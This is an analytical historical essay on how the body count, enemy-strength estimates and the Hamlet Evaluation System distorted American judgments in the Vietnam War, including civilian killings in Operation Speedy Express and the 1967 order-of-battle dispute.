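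Officers who served under Ewell remember heavy pressure to produce bodies. Major William Taylor told Turse that the body count was "the most important measure of success". Once, when Taylor was flying over rice paddies with Hunt, the door gunner opened fire. Hunt said they had just killed two Viet Cong, and he reported the kills. Taylor had seen no weapons and nobody had shot at them, so he asked how Hunt could tell. Hunt answered that the dead had worn black pajamas. Taylor said he thought farm workers wore those, and Hunt told him that they didn't in that area.

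A soldier who signed his letters "Concerned Sergeant" described how officers got round a rule meant to protect civilians. When an artillery observer refused to fire into a village because his map marked it as populated, the battalion commander falsely declared that the company was in contact with the enemy so that the observer would fire. Turse identifies the commander in the letters as David Hackworth, who later publicly blamed Ewell and Hunt for the slaughter of innocent civilians. Hackworth's account of the pressure agrees with the sergeant's, but he had an obvious reason to blame his superiors.

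### Checking the bodies against the weapons

The division reported 14.6 enemy dead for every weapon it captured. Weapons were harder to invent than bodies, and they helped distinguish guerrillas, who usually carried them, from farmers, who didn't. The ratio is only a rough check on a body count, since troops also find weapons in hidden stores and sometimes miss those beside the dead. It is most informative when it differs greatly from the ratio in similar operations.

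| Operation | Reported enemy dead | Weapons captured | Dead per weapon | Dead per American killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction City, several divisions near the Cambodian border, February–May 1967 | 2,728 | 591 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Quyet Chien, mainly the 9th Division in the delta, August–November 1968 | 1,571 | 390 | 4.0 | 17 |
| Speedy Express, 9th Division in the delta, December 1968–May 1969 | 10,899 | 748 | 14.6 | 41–45 |

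(The range in the last row arises because sources give either 242 or 267 American dead.)

Quyet Chien is the better comparison, because the same division fought it under the same general in the same region, and it ended the day before Speedy Express began. Between the two operations, the reported dead rose sevenfold, but the number of captured weapons didn't quite double. At Quyet Chien's ratio of dead to weapons, the 748 weapons captured in Speedy Express would correspond to about 3,000 enemy dead. That isn't a reliable estimate of how many guerrillas the division killed, but it shows how large a gap between reported dead and captured weapons needs explaining.

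Deagle, an officer who had been an aide to both Ewell and Hunt, found a similar discrepancy inside the division. One of its ten infantry battalions accounted for 40 percent of the weapons captured. Unless that battalion also did about 40 percent of the killing, the other nine were probably reporting many unarmed people as enemy dead. Deagle may have welcomed this finding because the battalion was his own, but he had also warned Ewell directly that the pressure on the artillery would kill a lot of civilians.

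### The division's explanations

Officers gave several reasons for the low weapons count. One officer told Kevin Buckley, *Newsweek*'s Saigon bureau chief, that the Viet Cong were shot "before they could get to their weapons". In *Pacification's Deadly Price*, Buckley (1972) calls this highly implausible. It could be true of some men whom a helicopter surprised in the open, but in those cases the gunner had fired at an unarmed person in a field. Vietnamese villagers repeatedly told Buckley that such people were farmers at work.

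MACV said that many guerrillas had no firearms of their own. Buckley calls that "patently false" and says there is evidence against it, but he does not present that evidence. The comparison with Quyet Chien also casts doubt on MACV's explanation, which would require the enemy to have lost most of its rifles within a few months.

Another explanation was the terrain, since a guerrilla could drop his rifle into a canal or a flooded paddy. According to the Concerned Sergeant, soldiers had to turn in any weapon they reported capturing, so they claimed that gunfire had destroyed it or that it had fallen in the water. They kept saying this in the dry season, when many canals and all the paddies in some places were dry. Speedy Express took place mostly in the dry season. The division found far more weapons per body during Quyet Chien, which took place mostly in the rains, when weapons should have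 been harder to find.

The best explanation for the small number of weapons recovered was that helicopter crews did much of the killing, often at night, and that searching mined ground for rifles would have cost American lives. MACV's records support this. In a battle on 23 March, infantry and aircraft fought two enemy companies from mid-afternoon into the night and reported 77 dead and 20 weapons. In attacks on the nights of 24, 28 and 30 March, helicopter crews reported 96 dead and no weapons. But this explanation also implies that nobody could reach the bodies to check who the dead were. When Buckley asked Abrams's spokesman how the command had determined that the unarmed dead were enemy soldiers, the spokesman said he had no way of answering.

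### How many were civilians

In 1971, Alex Shimkin, a *Newsweek* stringer who spoke fluent Vietnamese, noticed the ratio of bodies to weapons in MACV's press releases and other official documents. He and Buckley then spent months interviewing officials and travelling through Kien Hoa province, the centre of the operation, by jeep, boat and raft.

They also found figures from outside the chain of command. The civilian hospital in Ben Tre, the provincial capital, treated 1,882 civilians for war wounds during Speedy Express. American or allied fire had wounded 1,431 of them, or 76 percent, and Viet Cong fire had wounded 451. In March, when the division claimed its record body count of more than 3,000, the figures were 343 and 25, which put the American and allied share at 93 percent. One hospital's records can't give a total for the province, and badly wounded people often died on the way there,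 but the hospital's staff had no stake in the division's kill ratio.

An American official with long experience in the delta told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the 10,899 dead were noncombatants. The Inspector General's 1972 report found no way to determine the exact number, but HistoryNet quotes its conclusion that "a fairly solid case can be constructed" for several thousand civilian casualties, which it estimated at 5,000 to 7,000. "Casualties" can include the wounded, so this estimate can't safely be subtracted from the body count. If they were all deaths, and the division had counted them all as enemy, civilians would make up 46 to 64 percent of the body count.

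A Viet Cong report from December 1969 accused the division of slaughtering 3,000 people in four months. Turse writes that American officials almost certainly dismissed it as propaganda. The Army's later estimate, which covered six months, was higher even on a monthly basis.

### What happened to the complaints

The Concerned Sergeant wrote to Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, in May 1970. He estimated that the four battalions of a brigade killed 1,200 to 1,500 people a month, though he acknowledged that his figures were guesses. Even if only a tenth of those killings were murders, he wrote, that was "a My Lay each month for over a year". American troops had massacred more than 500 civilians in the village of My Lai in 1968.

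R. Kenley Webster, the Army's acting general counsel, took the letter seriously and asked a respected Vietnam veteran to review it. The reviewer wrote that an officer's career could depend on the body count. He thought that where commanders also tied rest, leave and medals to the count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would seem "practically irresistible". Webster passed the assessment to the Secretary of the Army, who discussed the allegations with Abrams. Neither man opened an investigation.

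More than a year later, the Army's criminal investigators began looking for the sergeant. According to an internal memo, the purpose was to keep his complaints from reaching Ronald Dellums, a congressman who was holding hearings on war crimes. In September 1971 the investigators tentatively identified him as George Lewis, who had served in the division. A civilian lawyer for the Army then advised that it could discount anonymous letters, and officials closed the case. Turse found no record that anyone spoke to Lewis. The Army never court-martialed any of the division's soldiers for killing civilians during the operation.

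Buckley sent his first draft to New York in January 1972, but *Newsweek* held it until June and cut it from about 4,700 words to 1,800. According to The Nation's *The Vietnam Exposé That Wasn’t*, an editor told him that another story about civilian deaths would be a "gratuitous" attack on the Nixon administration. Robert Komer, who had run the American pacification programme, then attacked the published story in a letter that the magazine printed. A year earlier, he had written privately that similar allegations rang "all too true".

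In their study, Ewell and Hunt denied that they were obsessed with body count and argued that their methods had ended up "unbrutalizing" the war. The study never mentions Speedy Express by name. Hunt's history of the division, published decades later, doesn't name it either, an omission that Truthdig's *Mortal Sins of Omission* criticizes.

### Improving the number and inventing it

In 2006 Hunt told an interviewer he found it unbelievable that people would shoot innocent civilians just to raise a body count. He may have been sincere, but the division's methods could lead to civilians being shot and the body count rising even if hardly anyone intended it.

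Suppose, using invented numbers, that a commander's foot patrols kill 100 guerrillas a month and lose ten men. His night helicopters kill 300 people a month and lose three men, but only 60 of the dead are guerrillas. An analyst who compares kill ratios gets 10 to 1 for the patrols and 100 to 1 for the helicopters, so he recommends more helicopters. If the commander then gives up the patrols entirely, he reports 300 dead a month instead of 100. The count is accurate, but 240 of the dead are civilians, and he is killing 40 fewer guerrillas a month than the patrols did.

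Suppose a lazier commander keeps his patrols as they were and falsely reports 300 dead. Headquarters receives the same body count from both men. The liar has killed 100 guerrillas and no farmers. The honest commander has done worse at the war, but an inspector who counted the bodies would find his report accurate.

Killing unarmed people improves the kill ratio because they don't shoot back, so the number of dead rises without any American deaths. The division's habit of shooting people who ran made this worse. Le Quan Cong, who led a Viet Cong platoon during the operation, later said that civilians ran while his soldiers stayed in their fighting positions. If he was right, the habit led the division to shoot civilians rather than soldiers. Better analysis could not correct this as long as dead civilians and dead soldiers were both counted as enemy in measuring success. Ewell and Hunt admit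 in their preface that they often could not determine "exactly what factors made the operations go so well".

The real case was less clear-cut than the example, because some of the division's officers probably invented bodies too. The operation also reduced Viet Cong control of Kien Hoa from 45 to 24 percent of the province, and officials counted some 120,000 people as newly pacified. Ewell, who believed that only brute force could break the Viet Cong's hold on the delta, could have cited those figures in support. But the bombardment had driven many people off their land and into refugee centres. John Paul Vann, who took charge of pacification in the delta during the operation, found that the division had alienated the population.

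A War on the Rocks article, drawing on Daddis, argues that the body count did most of its damage in field units, not at MACV. Speedy Express largely supports that argument, but it also reflects poorly on MACV. Abrams praised the division even though MACV had both the body count and the weapons count. Shimkin, working for a magazine, found the problem by comparing two numbers MACV had already released.

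## The 1967 dispute over how many enemies there were

An order of battle is an intelligence estimate of an enemy's units and total strength. A strategy of attrition needs one as much as it needs a body count, because the same losses can nearly destroy a small force and leave a large one able to fight for years. If the enemy lost 150,000 men it couldn't replace, a force of 200,000 would have 50,000 left, while a force of 600,000 would have 450,000. In 1967 some American officials argued for a total near 200,000 and others for one near 600,000.

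### Counting from captured documents

Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, began studying Viet Cong morale in 1965. So many guerrillas were deserting or changing sides that he wondered how large the whole force was. MACV put it at about 280,000, including North Vietnamese troops.

Part of that figure went back to early 1962, when MACV estimated that the Viet Cong had 100,000 guerrillas and militiamen, known together as irregulars. George Allen, whose team came up with the number, later called it a "guesstimate", according to Ford, a former CIA officer, in his history *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. In September 1967 MACV was still officially reporting 112,760 irregulars, a number precise enough to look like a count, though it hadn't changed for over a year and a half.

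Adams complained that nobody in American intelligence had researched the size of these forces between early 1962 and September 1966. There was plenty of material by then, because American troops had been capturing enemy documents in large numbers since the second half of 1965. His memo, the CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), describes a study he finished in late 1966. The study put the irregulars alone at 250,000 to 300,000, and most of its 83 footnotes cited captured documents. The CIA didn't publish it, on the grounds that MACV was about to publish its own study. A few weeks later, analysts received a captured document with the enemy's own figure for early 1966, 330,000. By then Adams estimated the whole enemy force at 600,000.

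An obvious weakness of Adams's method was that the Viet Cong had a reporting chain too, and a village official might exaggerate his strength to impress his superiors, just as an American battalion commander might. Adams admitted this. He answered that long experience with the documents had convinced him they were, in essence, honestly written, and that Viet Cong offices competed fiercely for manpower, which gave some of them a reason to understate what they had. His answer is plausible, but it depends heavily on one analyst's judgment of his sources.

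Ford disputes Adams's later claim to have been a lone voice. In May 1967 the CIA told the State Department that the enemy total was probably about 500,000 and might be higher, when MACV's figure was 292,000. Allen recalled that Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, told him in July that he agreed with the 500,000 estimate but had to stay under 300,000. McNamara also doubted MACV's figures, and in April he had taken the unusual step of asking the CIA, a civilian agency, for regular independent estimates of enemy strength.

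### Who counted as the enemy

The American intelligence agencies had to settle the matter in a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment for the president and his advisers. An interim estimate that August, *SNIE 14.3 1 67*, divided the communists in South Vietnam into five categories:

- regular forces, meaning North Vietnamese units and the organised units of the Viet Cong;
- administrative service units, which supported the regulars;
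- guerrillas;
- self-defence forces, the part-time militia of the villages and hamlets, some of them secret members in areas the government held;
- political cadres, who ran the Viet Cong's own administration.

It gave no figures for the last four, because the agencies were still working them out. Most of the argument was about these four, since the CIA accepted that MACV's data on regular units were fairly reliable.

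Adams reviewed the draft of the final estimate on 9 November. It gave numbers for three categories but none for two others, although MACV's staff had estimated those as well.

| Category | Counted in the draft | Left out, by MACV's own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Regular forces | 118,000 | |
| Administrative service | 35,000–40,000 | |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 | |
| Political cadres | | 75,000–85,000 |
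| Self-defence forces | | 100,000 |
| Secret self-defence forces | | 20,000 |
| Total | 223,000–248,000 | 195,000–205,000 |

Adding the two columns gives 418,000 to 453,000. Adams thought the total was "something over half a million". So roughly three-quarters of the gap between him and the draft came from leaving out people both sides believed existed. The rest came from disagreement about evidence. For instance, Adams wanted the upper limit for guerrillas raised from 90,000 to at least 120,000, and thought there were at least 100,000 political cadres.

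MACV had a reasonable case for leaving out the militia. They were part-time and varied greatly from place to place, and there was little hard intelligence about them. Komer, the pacification chief, called them "low-grade part-time hamlet self-defense forces". A farmer who stands watch twice a week probably doesn't belong in a count of men who could storm a provincial capital. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts, also came to think that insisting on his agency's higher figure would have been simplistic, because the evidence was "spongy".

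The CIA's officers in Saigon, by contrast, pointed out that villagers in the militia did jobs for the Viet Cong that full-time uniformed soldiers did for the Americans and South Vietnamese, so comparing the two sides' totals was misleading. George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, wrote that the Viet Cong "not infrequently" gave irregulars combat tasks.

The most serious problem was in the arithmetic of attrition.

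American units reported dead militiamen as enemies killed, and MACV subtracted them from the enemy's strength. If that strength didn't include living militiamen, MACV was subtracting people it hadn't counted. For years, MACV had included the militia in its total, using the guess from 1962. It therefore did both things Yankelovich describes in his second step, first giving the militia an arbitrary value and then disregarding them.

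### Bargaining in Saigon

Richard Helms, the CIA director, was responsible for the final estimate. In June 1967 he called the question "the most important disagreement about the war" and told the two sides to resolve it. When they couldn't, he sent Carver to Saigon in September with a team that included Adams.

MACV's officers refused to accept any total above 298,000. Carver cabled Helms that Westmoreland had evidently given instructions "tantamount to direct order" to stay under 300,000. Major General Phillip Davidson, Westmoreland's intelligence chief, told Carver that MACV's figures were its final offer. Komer lectured Carver for an hour, arguing against giving any number for the irregulars because it would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

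Ford documents that senior officials worried openly about the press. In August Creighton Abrams, then Westmoreland's deputy, had warned Washington that including the militia would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, while MACV had been giving reporters a figure of about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success," he wrote, and newsmen would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, gave Johnson a similar warning. In October the ambassador, Ellsworth Bunker, cabled the White House that a leak would be "devastating".

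Abrams was partly right. The enemy hadn't gained more than 120,000 men over the summer, and a careless reporter could easily have written that it had. But MACV could have explained that it had found people it had previously missed, and published corrected figures for earlier years.

After three days of argument Carver gave way. On 14 September the two sides agreed on 249,000 for the enemy's forces, with 85,000 political cadres listed separately and no figure for the militia. Adams, who called the process "rug bazaar bargaining", was furious. Several participants later said that Helms had ordered Carver to settle, but Carver denied it and Helms didn't remember doing so. Helms recalled thinking that the agencies needed an agreed figure and that "it didn't mean a damn" which one. He was also arguing with the military over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and may not have wanted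 a second dispute.

The final estimate appeared on 13 November. Ford adds its regulars and guerrillas to get at most 208,000, a total that apparently excludes the service troops. The equivalent estimate in July 1966 had given 285,000 to 305,000. The new estimate put its numbers at the front. Deep in the text, it explained that its categories had changed and that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger than its military force.

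MACV then announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. The older total had included the militia and the new one did not, so comparing the two would lead to a falsely optimistic conclusion. A CIA officer who saw the announcement in draft called it "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village". Still, the enemy may well have been shrinking. Adams's own figures imply that the number of guerrillas had fallen since early 1966, and he accepted that the population under Viet Cong control had fallen by about 30 percent. If MACV had used the larger total consistently, it might still have been able to report a decline.

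### What Tet showed

On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy "sees the strength of his forces steadily declining". Ten weeks later the communists launched the Tet Offensive. Time's *The Strategy and Tactics of Peace in Viet Nam* reported that they lost some 36,000 dead in a few weeks, "about one-sixth of their entire forces". That would make the whole force about 216,000, close to the November estimate. If the force numbered half a million, as Adams estimated, the same deaths were about 7 percent of it.

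The Tet Offensive showed that the enemy could do far more than Westmoreland had led the public to expect, but not how many enemies there were. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the attacks proved that the agreed figures had been "essentially in the right ball park", but a larger force could also have failed after such heavy losses. Tet seems to support the CIA's position on the militia, since Ford writes that local and irregular forces played a large part in the offensive. The intelligence agencies afterwards raised their totals towards the CIA's figures.

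A better total probably wouldn't have prevented the surprise by itself. In November and December the CIA's Saigon office sent three assessments, based largely on prisoners and captured documents, warning of a major nationwide offensive. Carver told the White House that the second rested on questionable assumptions. An official could have believed the low total and still taken the warnings seriously, because 250,000 men could attack many towns.

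### Westmoreland's lawsuit

Adams resigned from the CIA in 1973 and later advised CBS on a documentary, *The Uncounted Enemy*, which the network broadcast in January 1982. It accused Westmoreland's command of manipulating the estimates so that the United States would seem to be winning. Westmoreland sued CBS, Adams and others for libel, seeking $120 million.

Hawkins and his former superior, General Joseph McChristian, testified that the 300,000 ceiling had been set for political reasons and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. Their testimony is better evidence than Allen's recollections of private conversations, because both men had worked for Westmoreland, while Allen had been on the other side of the dispute. Westmoreland dropped the suit in February 1985, before the jury reached a verdict, so the trial never settled whether he had deceived anyone. It could hardly have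 established the number of Viet Cong in any case.

### Arms through Sihanoukville

MACV was more accurate than the CIA in a later dispute over communist supply routes. From December 1966, Chinese ships delivered weapons to Sihanoukville, a port in Cambodia, and Cambodian army trucks carried most of them towards communist bases on the South Vietnamese border. MACV thought this was a major supply route, while the CIA thought most supplies still came overland through Laos.

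In mid-1970 the CIA estimated that the ships had delivered 7,100 tons of ordnance, while MACV estimated 17,800. A Cambodian officer who had managed the traffic then gave the CIA about 12,000 pages of shipping records, which showed that the ships had delivered about 21,000 tons. MACV's estimate was about 15 percent too low, and the CIA's was about two-thirds too low.

The CIA's analysts went wrong partly because they were strict about which reports they accepted. They distrusted reports from low-level agents, many of which were second-hand or invented. Their estimate depended largely on their rules for accepting a report. In late 1968 they calculated that confirmed deliveries over 21 months totaled only 1,600 or 1,700 tons. Including possible deliveries raised this to between 7,000 and 8,000 tons, while MACV's figure for the same period was over 13,000.

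They were much less strict about evidence for the route through Laos. They had hardly any reports of arms reaching the southern part of South Vietnam overland, but they believed it was happening because the route had enough capacity to supply the enemy's forces and they assumed Hanoi wouldn't rely on a port that Cambodia's ruler could close. The shipping records showed that the overland route had carried less than 4 percent as much ordnance to that area as the port had.

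MACV's method wasn't especially good either. Abrams supported his case by citing the number of reports that described arms shipments, but the reports varied in reliability, and one rumour can produce several of them. MACV also mistook some grain shipments for arms. The high estimate suited MACV because it strengthened the case for extending the war into Cambodia. It could still have been roughly right, but neither side could check it until someone produced the shipping records.

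## The Hamlet Evaluation System: rating villages by computer

Body counts and estimates of enemy strength left out most of the people the war was about. In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a computer system that would measure progress in the countryside. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* reports that he had been impressed by a paper-based US Marine system that covered "intangible" matters such as villagers' attitudes to the government. He wanted something similar for all hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village.

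This request is hard to reconcile with the story about the x-factor, because McNamara was now paying people to try to measure what rural Vietnamese felt. One of the designers was George Allen, whose team had made the 1962 guess at the number of Viet Cong irregulars.

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) began in January 1967 and became the war's most ambitious measurement project. Officials could use it to summarise more than 11,000 hamlets in a single percentage.

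### Letters from the districts

American officers stationed in the districts advised the South Vietnamese officials who governed them. Each month the adviser graded every hamlet in his district on 18 indicators, half of them about security and half about development, such as schools, clinics and public works. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America’s Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, gives the meaning of the overall grades:

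| Grade | Typical conditions |
|---|---|
| A | Enemy troops very unlikely to have entered that month; adequate local security day and night; no Viet Cong taxes |
| B | Much like A, but weaker security at night and perhaps occasional Viet Cong taxes |
| C | Marginal security at night; some hidden Viet Cong activity; the government's hamlet chief usually present only in daylight |
| D | Enemy troops likely to have entered that month; marginal security at any hour |
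| E | The Viet Cong the main authority day and night, though government forces might visit |
| V | Full Viet Cong control |

The Army hired a research company, Simulmatics, to find out how reliable these grades were. Its researchers went into the field in August 1967 and interviewed advisers in 40 districts, about 18 percent of the districts that had an adviser. That implies roughly 220 advisers for the whole country, with an average of about 50 hamlets each, but the load was uneven. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) gives figures for 39 advisers, of whom 17 rated fewer than 40 hamlets and six rated 80 or more.

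An adviser rating 50 hamlets on 18 indicators had 900 ratings to make each month. Advisers spent 12.3 hours on average filling out the report, which would be about 49 seconds per rating. This pace was more reasonable than it sounds because they picked up information during other work throughout the month, and most ratings didn't change from month to month. But it left little time to reconsider a hamlet that nobody had complained about.

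A third of the advisers visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets in a month. This was true of seven of the 11 who considered their district's security poor, compared with six of the other 28. Advisers therefore had the least direct knowledge of the districts where security was hardest to judge.

More than half of the 40 advisers had no training in Vietnamese. Thirty relied on the district chief as a source, although the ratings partly measured how well his own government was doing. In most districts, advisers said their only sources besides their own observations were Vietnamese. Many praised these sources highly, but an adviser who needed the district's interpreter to talk to a farmer had few ways to learn what the district chief wanted to keep from him.

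Twenty-eight of the 40 advisers also had difficulty translating what they saw into the form's categories. Some gave a hamlet the lowest grade for medical care because no mobile medical team had visited, even though a good government clinic was five kilometres away. (The full instructions allowed a higher grade, but these advisers had relied on the worksheet.) Others pointed out that the form had no place to record whether people were loyal to the government. Loyalty was arguably the most important thing to know about a hamlet, and McNamara had admired the Marines' system partly because it was meant to cover attitudes.

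The designers asked advisers to record how confident they were in their ratings. Only 13 of the 40 advisers considered this essential. Most of the others thought the confidence levels were too ambiguous to be very useful.

### The national percentage

Computers added up the population of the hamlets with each grade by district, by province and for the whole country. Officials in Washington usually counted A, B and C hamlets together as "relatively secure". By the end of 1967 about two-thirds of the population lived in such places. This exceeded the 60 percent goal that leaders had set in Honolulu in 1966, and the Johnson administration cited the figure as a sign of progress.

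The total depended heavily on which grades officials counted as secure. They counted A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure", although the government's own chief usually left a C hamlet before dark. Of the 106 hamlets where Simulmatics held interviews, one had an A, 45 had a B, 42 had a C and 18 had a D. The researchers hadn't chosen these hamlets to represent the country, but counting only As and Bs would have cut the secure share of the sample from 83 to 43 percent.

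The percentage of people living in secure hamlets can also rise because people flee. Suppose 100,000 people live in secure hamlets and 50,000 in insecure ones, so 67 percent are secure. If bombing drives 20,000 people from the insecure hamlets into a guarded town, the figure rises to 80 percent. Those 20,000 may well be safer from the Viet Cong, but the government has gained no hamlets and has probably lost some support.

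Changes in the ratings over time were hard to interpret because they didn't always reflect changes in the hamlets. After MACV revised the system in mid-1967, between 68 and 91 percent of the sampled advisers in each region changed ratings in a single month. An adviser might also change a grade because he had come to know a hamlet better. Pool and colleagues suggested marking such changes with an asterisk so that headquarters wouldn't mistake them for changes in the war.

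### Asking the villagers

To check the grades, Simulmatics sent Saigon University students to interview 543 residents and 66 officials in the 106 hamlets. Its analysts used the interviews to rate the hamlets on the same scale, then compared their ratings with the advisers'. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Compared with the adviser's ratings | Overall | Security | Development |
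|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Simulmatics' analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary residents | 0.07 | – | – |

Pool and colleagues concluded that HES was "basically sound" from the national level down to the district, and reasonably reliable on security trends. They were less satisfied with the development ratings, on which advisers were substantially more optimistic than everyone else.

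The evidence from residents is much weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. Advisers and residents came within one letter grade of each other in 68.9 percent of hamlets, but chance would have produced 66.8 percent. Residents may have known little about some of the topics or been wary of students from Saigon asking about the Viet Cong, so their answers can't be taken as the truth either. The researchers said they had tested reliability, meaning whether different observers agree, and had no independent measure of what was true.

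The advisers' agreement with the hamlet chiefs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 18 of the 40 advisers used village and hamlet chiefs as sources. If a chief tells the adviser and the interviewer the same thing, the two ratings will match whether or not he is right. The analysts based their ratings on the interviews with chiefs and residents, so those ratings weren't fully independent of the chiefs either. The E and V hamlets were too dangerous to enter, so nobody could be interviewed there.

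The test was more reassuring about the advisers' honesty. Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers inflated their grades over their tours. Only two of the 40 advisers had felt direct pressure from their Vietnamese counterparts over a rating, and neither had given in. Province officials denied using the grades to judge an adviser's performance, and only one adviser said that thinking about his superior's reaction had affected his ratings.

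This is very different from what battalion commanders described with the body count, probably because hardly anyone's career depended on HES. Hardly anyone in the field used it. Staff officers complained that there was too much of it, or that machine records did not contain what they needed to know. The researchers wanted commanders to take it more seriously, but warned that added emphasis could sound like "a call to show progress". They clearly saw the danger that Goodhart's law describes, and proposed rewarding advisers for candour and accuracy.

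### Taking the grade away from the adviser

The Pentagon was less satisfied. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that two studies in 1968 found the advisers' subjective ratings did not always match actual conditions. In response, the government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version. McNamara had left office by then, so the later development of HES took place under his successors.

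In the revised system, which began as a pilot in July 1969, advisers no longer graded anything. They and their subordinates answered 169 questions, many of them plainly factual: whether the hamlet had a government chief, whether it had a market, whether the people the Viet Cong most wanted to kill slept at home. A computer turned the answers into a grade as follows:

1. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels, each of which covered one topic.
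2. For each submodel, it began by treating the hamlet as equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).
3. It then took each answer and asked how common that answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on, and shifted the probabilities towards the classes where the answer was common. This is Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence.
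4. It gave A five points, B four, C three, D two and E one, and averaged the points according to the final probabilities. The result was a continuous score between 1 and 5.
5. It rounded that score to the nearest whole number.
6. It combined the rounded scores two or three at a time, using fixed tables, until a single whole number remained. The printout for military planners showed only this number for each hamlet.

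This example of the calculation for one submodel uses only two questions and invented probabilities. People in danger from the Viet Cong sleep at home, a good sign, but the Viet Cong held a propaganda meeting that month, a bad sign.

| Class | Chance that people sleep at home | Chance of a propaganda meeting | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 points) | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.189 | 22% |
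| B (4 points) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.280 | 33% |
| C (3 points) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 24% |
| D (2 points) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 14% |
| E (1 point) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 7% |

(The starting probabilities are all equal, so they cancel out. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.849, gives the last column.)

The average comes to 3.49, which the computer rounds to 3. Suppose a neighbouring hamlet differs only in one trivial answer and scores 3.51, which the computer rounds to 4. Suppose also that both hamlets score 4 on a second submodel. The table for combining two scores averages them and rounds down, so the first hamlet's 3 and 4 become 3, or C, while the second hamlet's two 4s become 4, or B. An officer reading the printout sees two different grades and can't tell that the hamlets are practically identical.

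Sometimes the procedure even put hamlets in the wrong order. A hamlet with submodel scores of 4.49 and 3.49 averages 3.99, but the computer would round these to 4 and 3 and print a C. A hamlet that scored 3.51 on both would get a B despite its lower average. With 19 submodels, most tiny differences probably didn't change the final grade, but some did.

The designers got the probabilities in the middle columns by sending a questionnaire to field officers, whom they told had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. In the example above, if the officers' average for a propaganda meeting in an A hamlet had been 22 percent instead of 21, the first hamlet would have scored 3.51 as well.

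So the revised system still relied on subjective judgment. It based each grade on the averaged guesses of officers who mostly hadn't visited the hamlet, instead of the judgment of an adviser who perhaps had. There were decent reasons for this. The same standard now applied to every hamlet, and a new adviser could no longer change a grade just by being gloomier than his predecessor. The probabilities were also secret, so an adviser who wanted a better grade couldn't easily work out which answers to slant. But advisers no longer had any way to tell headquarters that the computer's grade was obviously wrong.

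### Hamlets on either side of the line

From 1970 military planners used the printed grades to help decide where to bomb. Corps commanders planned most air strikes in South Vietnam in advance under a fixed quota, and more than half of air attacks there were not responses to fresh intelligence. In planning strikes, the commanders considered a hamlet's security along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops.

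This allowed Dell and Querubin to study what the bombing itself did, which is normally very hard to determine. Bombed villages usually had more guerrillas than other villages, but that could simply be because the air force bombed places with guerrillas. A researcher needs to compare them with similar places that escaped bombing for some unrelated reason. Rounding created such comparisons, because whether a hamlet scored just above or just below a threshold was close to chance, and the planners couldn't see how close the score had been to the threshold.

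The computer had never printed or saved the continuous scores, so Dell and Querubin had to rebuild them. They found the officers' averaged probabilities in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an Army base in Washington. The answers to the 169 questions were on computer tapes that had survived only because of a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM. With both, they could reproduce every rounded score. They then compared hamlets just below a threshold with those just above it, using about 12,000 hamlets in more than 2,200 villages.

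Before the grades came out, the two groups were similar, and the Viet Cong had attacked around them about equally often since 1964. In the following quarter, the share of months in which bombs or shells landed near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for the hamlets just below the line, compared with an average of 28 percent. At the line between B and C, the chance of a strike in a given month was about 25 percent for the weakest Bs and 30 percent for the strongest Cs, which are roughly the odds the two hamlets in the example would have faced.

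The best check comes from the pilot year, 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to planners. If hamlets just below the line had differed in some other way that attracted bombing, they should have been bombed more that year too, but the estimated difference was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dell and Querubin also looked for differences in ground operations, naval attacks, local militias and development teams in the following quarter, and found none. The bombing therefore likely caused any later differences between hamlets on either side of the line.

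The Viet Cong got stronger and the government got weaker. The table shows the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount, a strike in 26 percent of months.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 |
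| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

The guerrilla squads are the most telling result, because they consisted of local people. More regular Viet Cong units might only mean that the enemy had moved men in from elsewhere, but a new village squad means that some residents had taken up arms. Nearby villages didn't become safer in exchange. Dell and Querubin think anger was probably the main reason. The Viet Cong were hard to tell from other villagers, and half the bombs from one common aircraft fell more than 447 feet from the target.

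The standard errors imply a range of roughly 5 to 49 points for the guerrilla squads and 2 to 47 for tax collection, so the direction of the effects is much more certain than their size. The thresholds changed bombing by only about 4 points over the rest of the war, and Dell and Querubin scaled the results up about sixfold to describe average bombing. The actual gap in guerrilla squads between hamlets on either side of a threshold was about 4.5 points.

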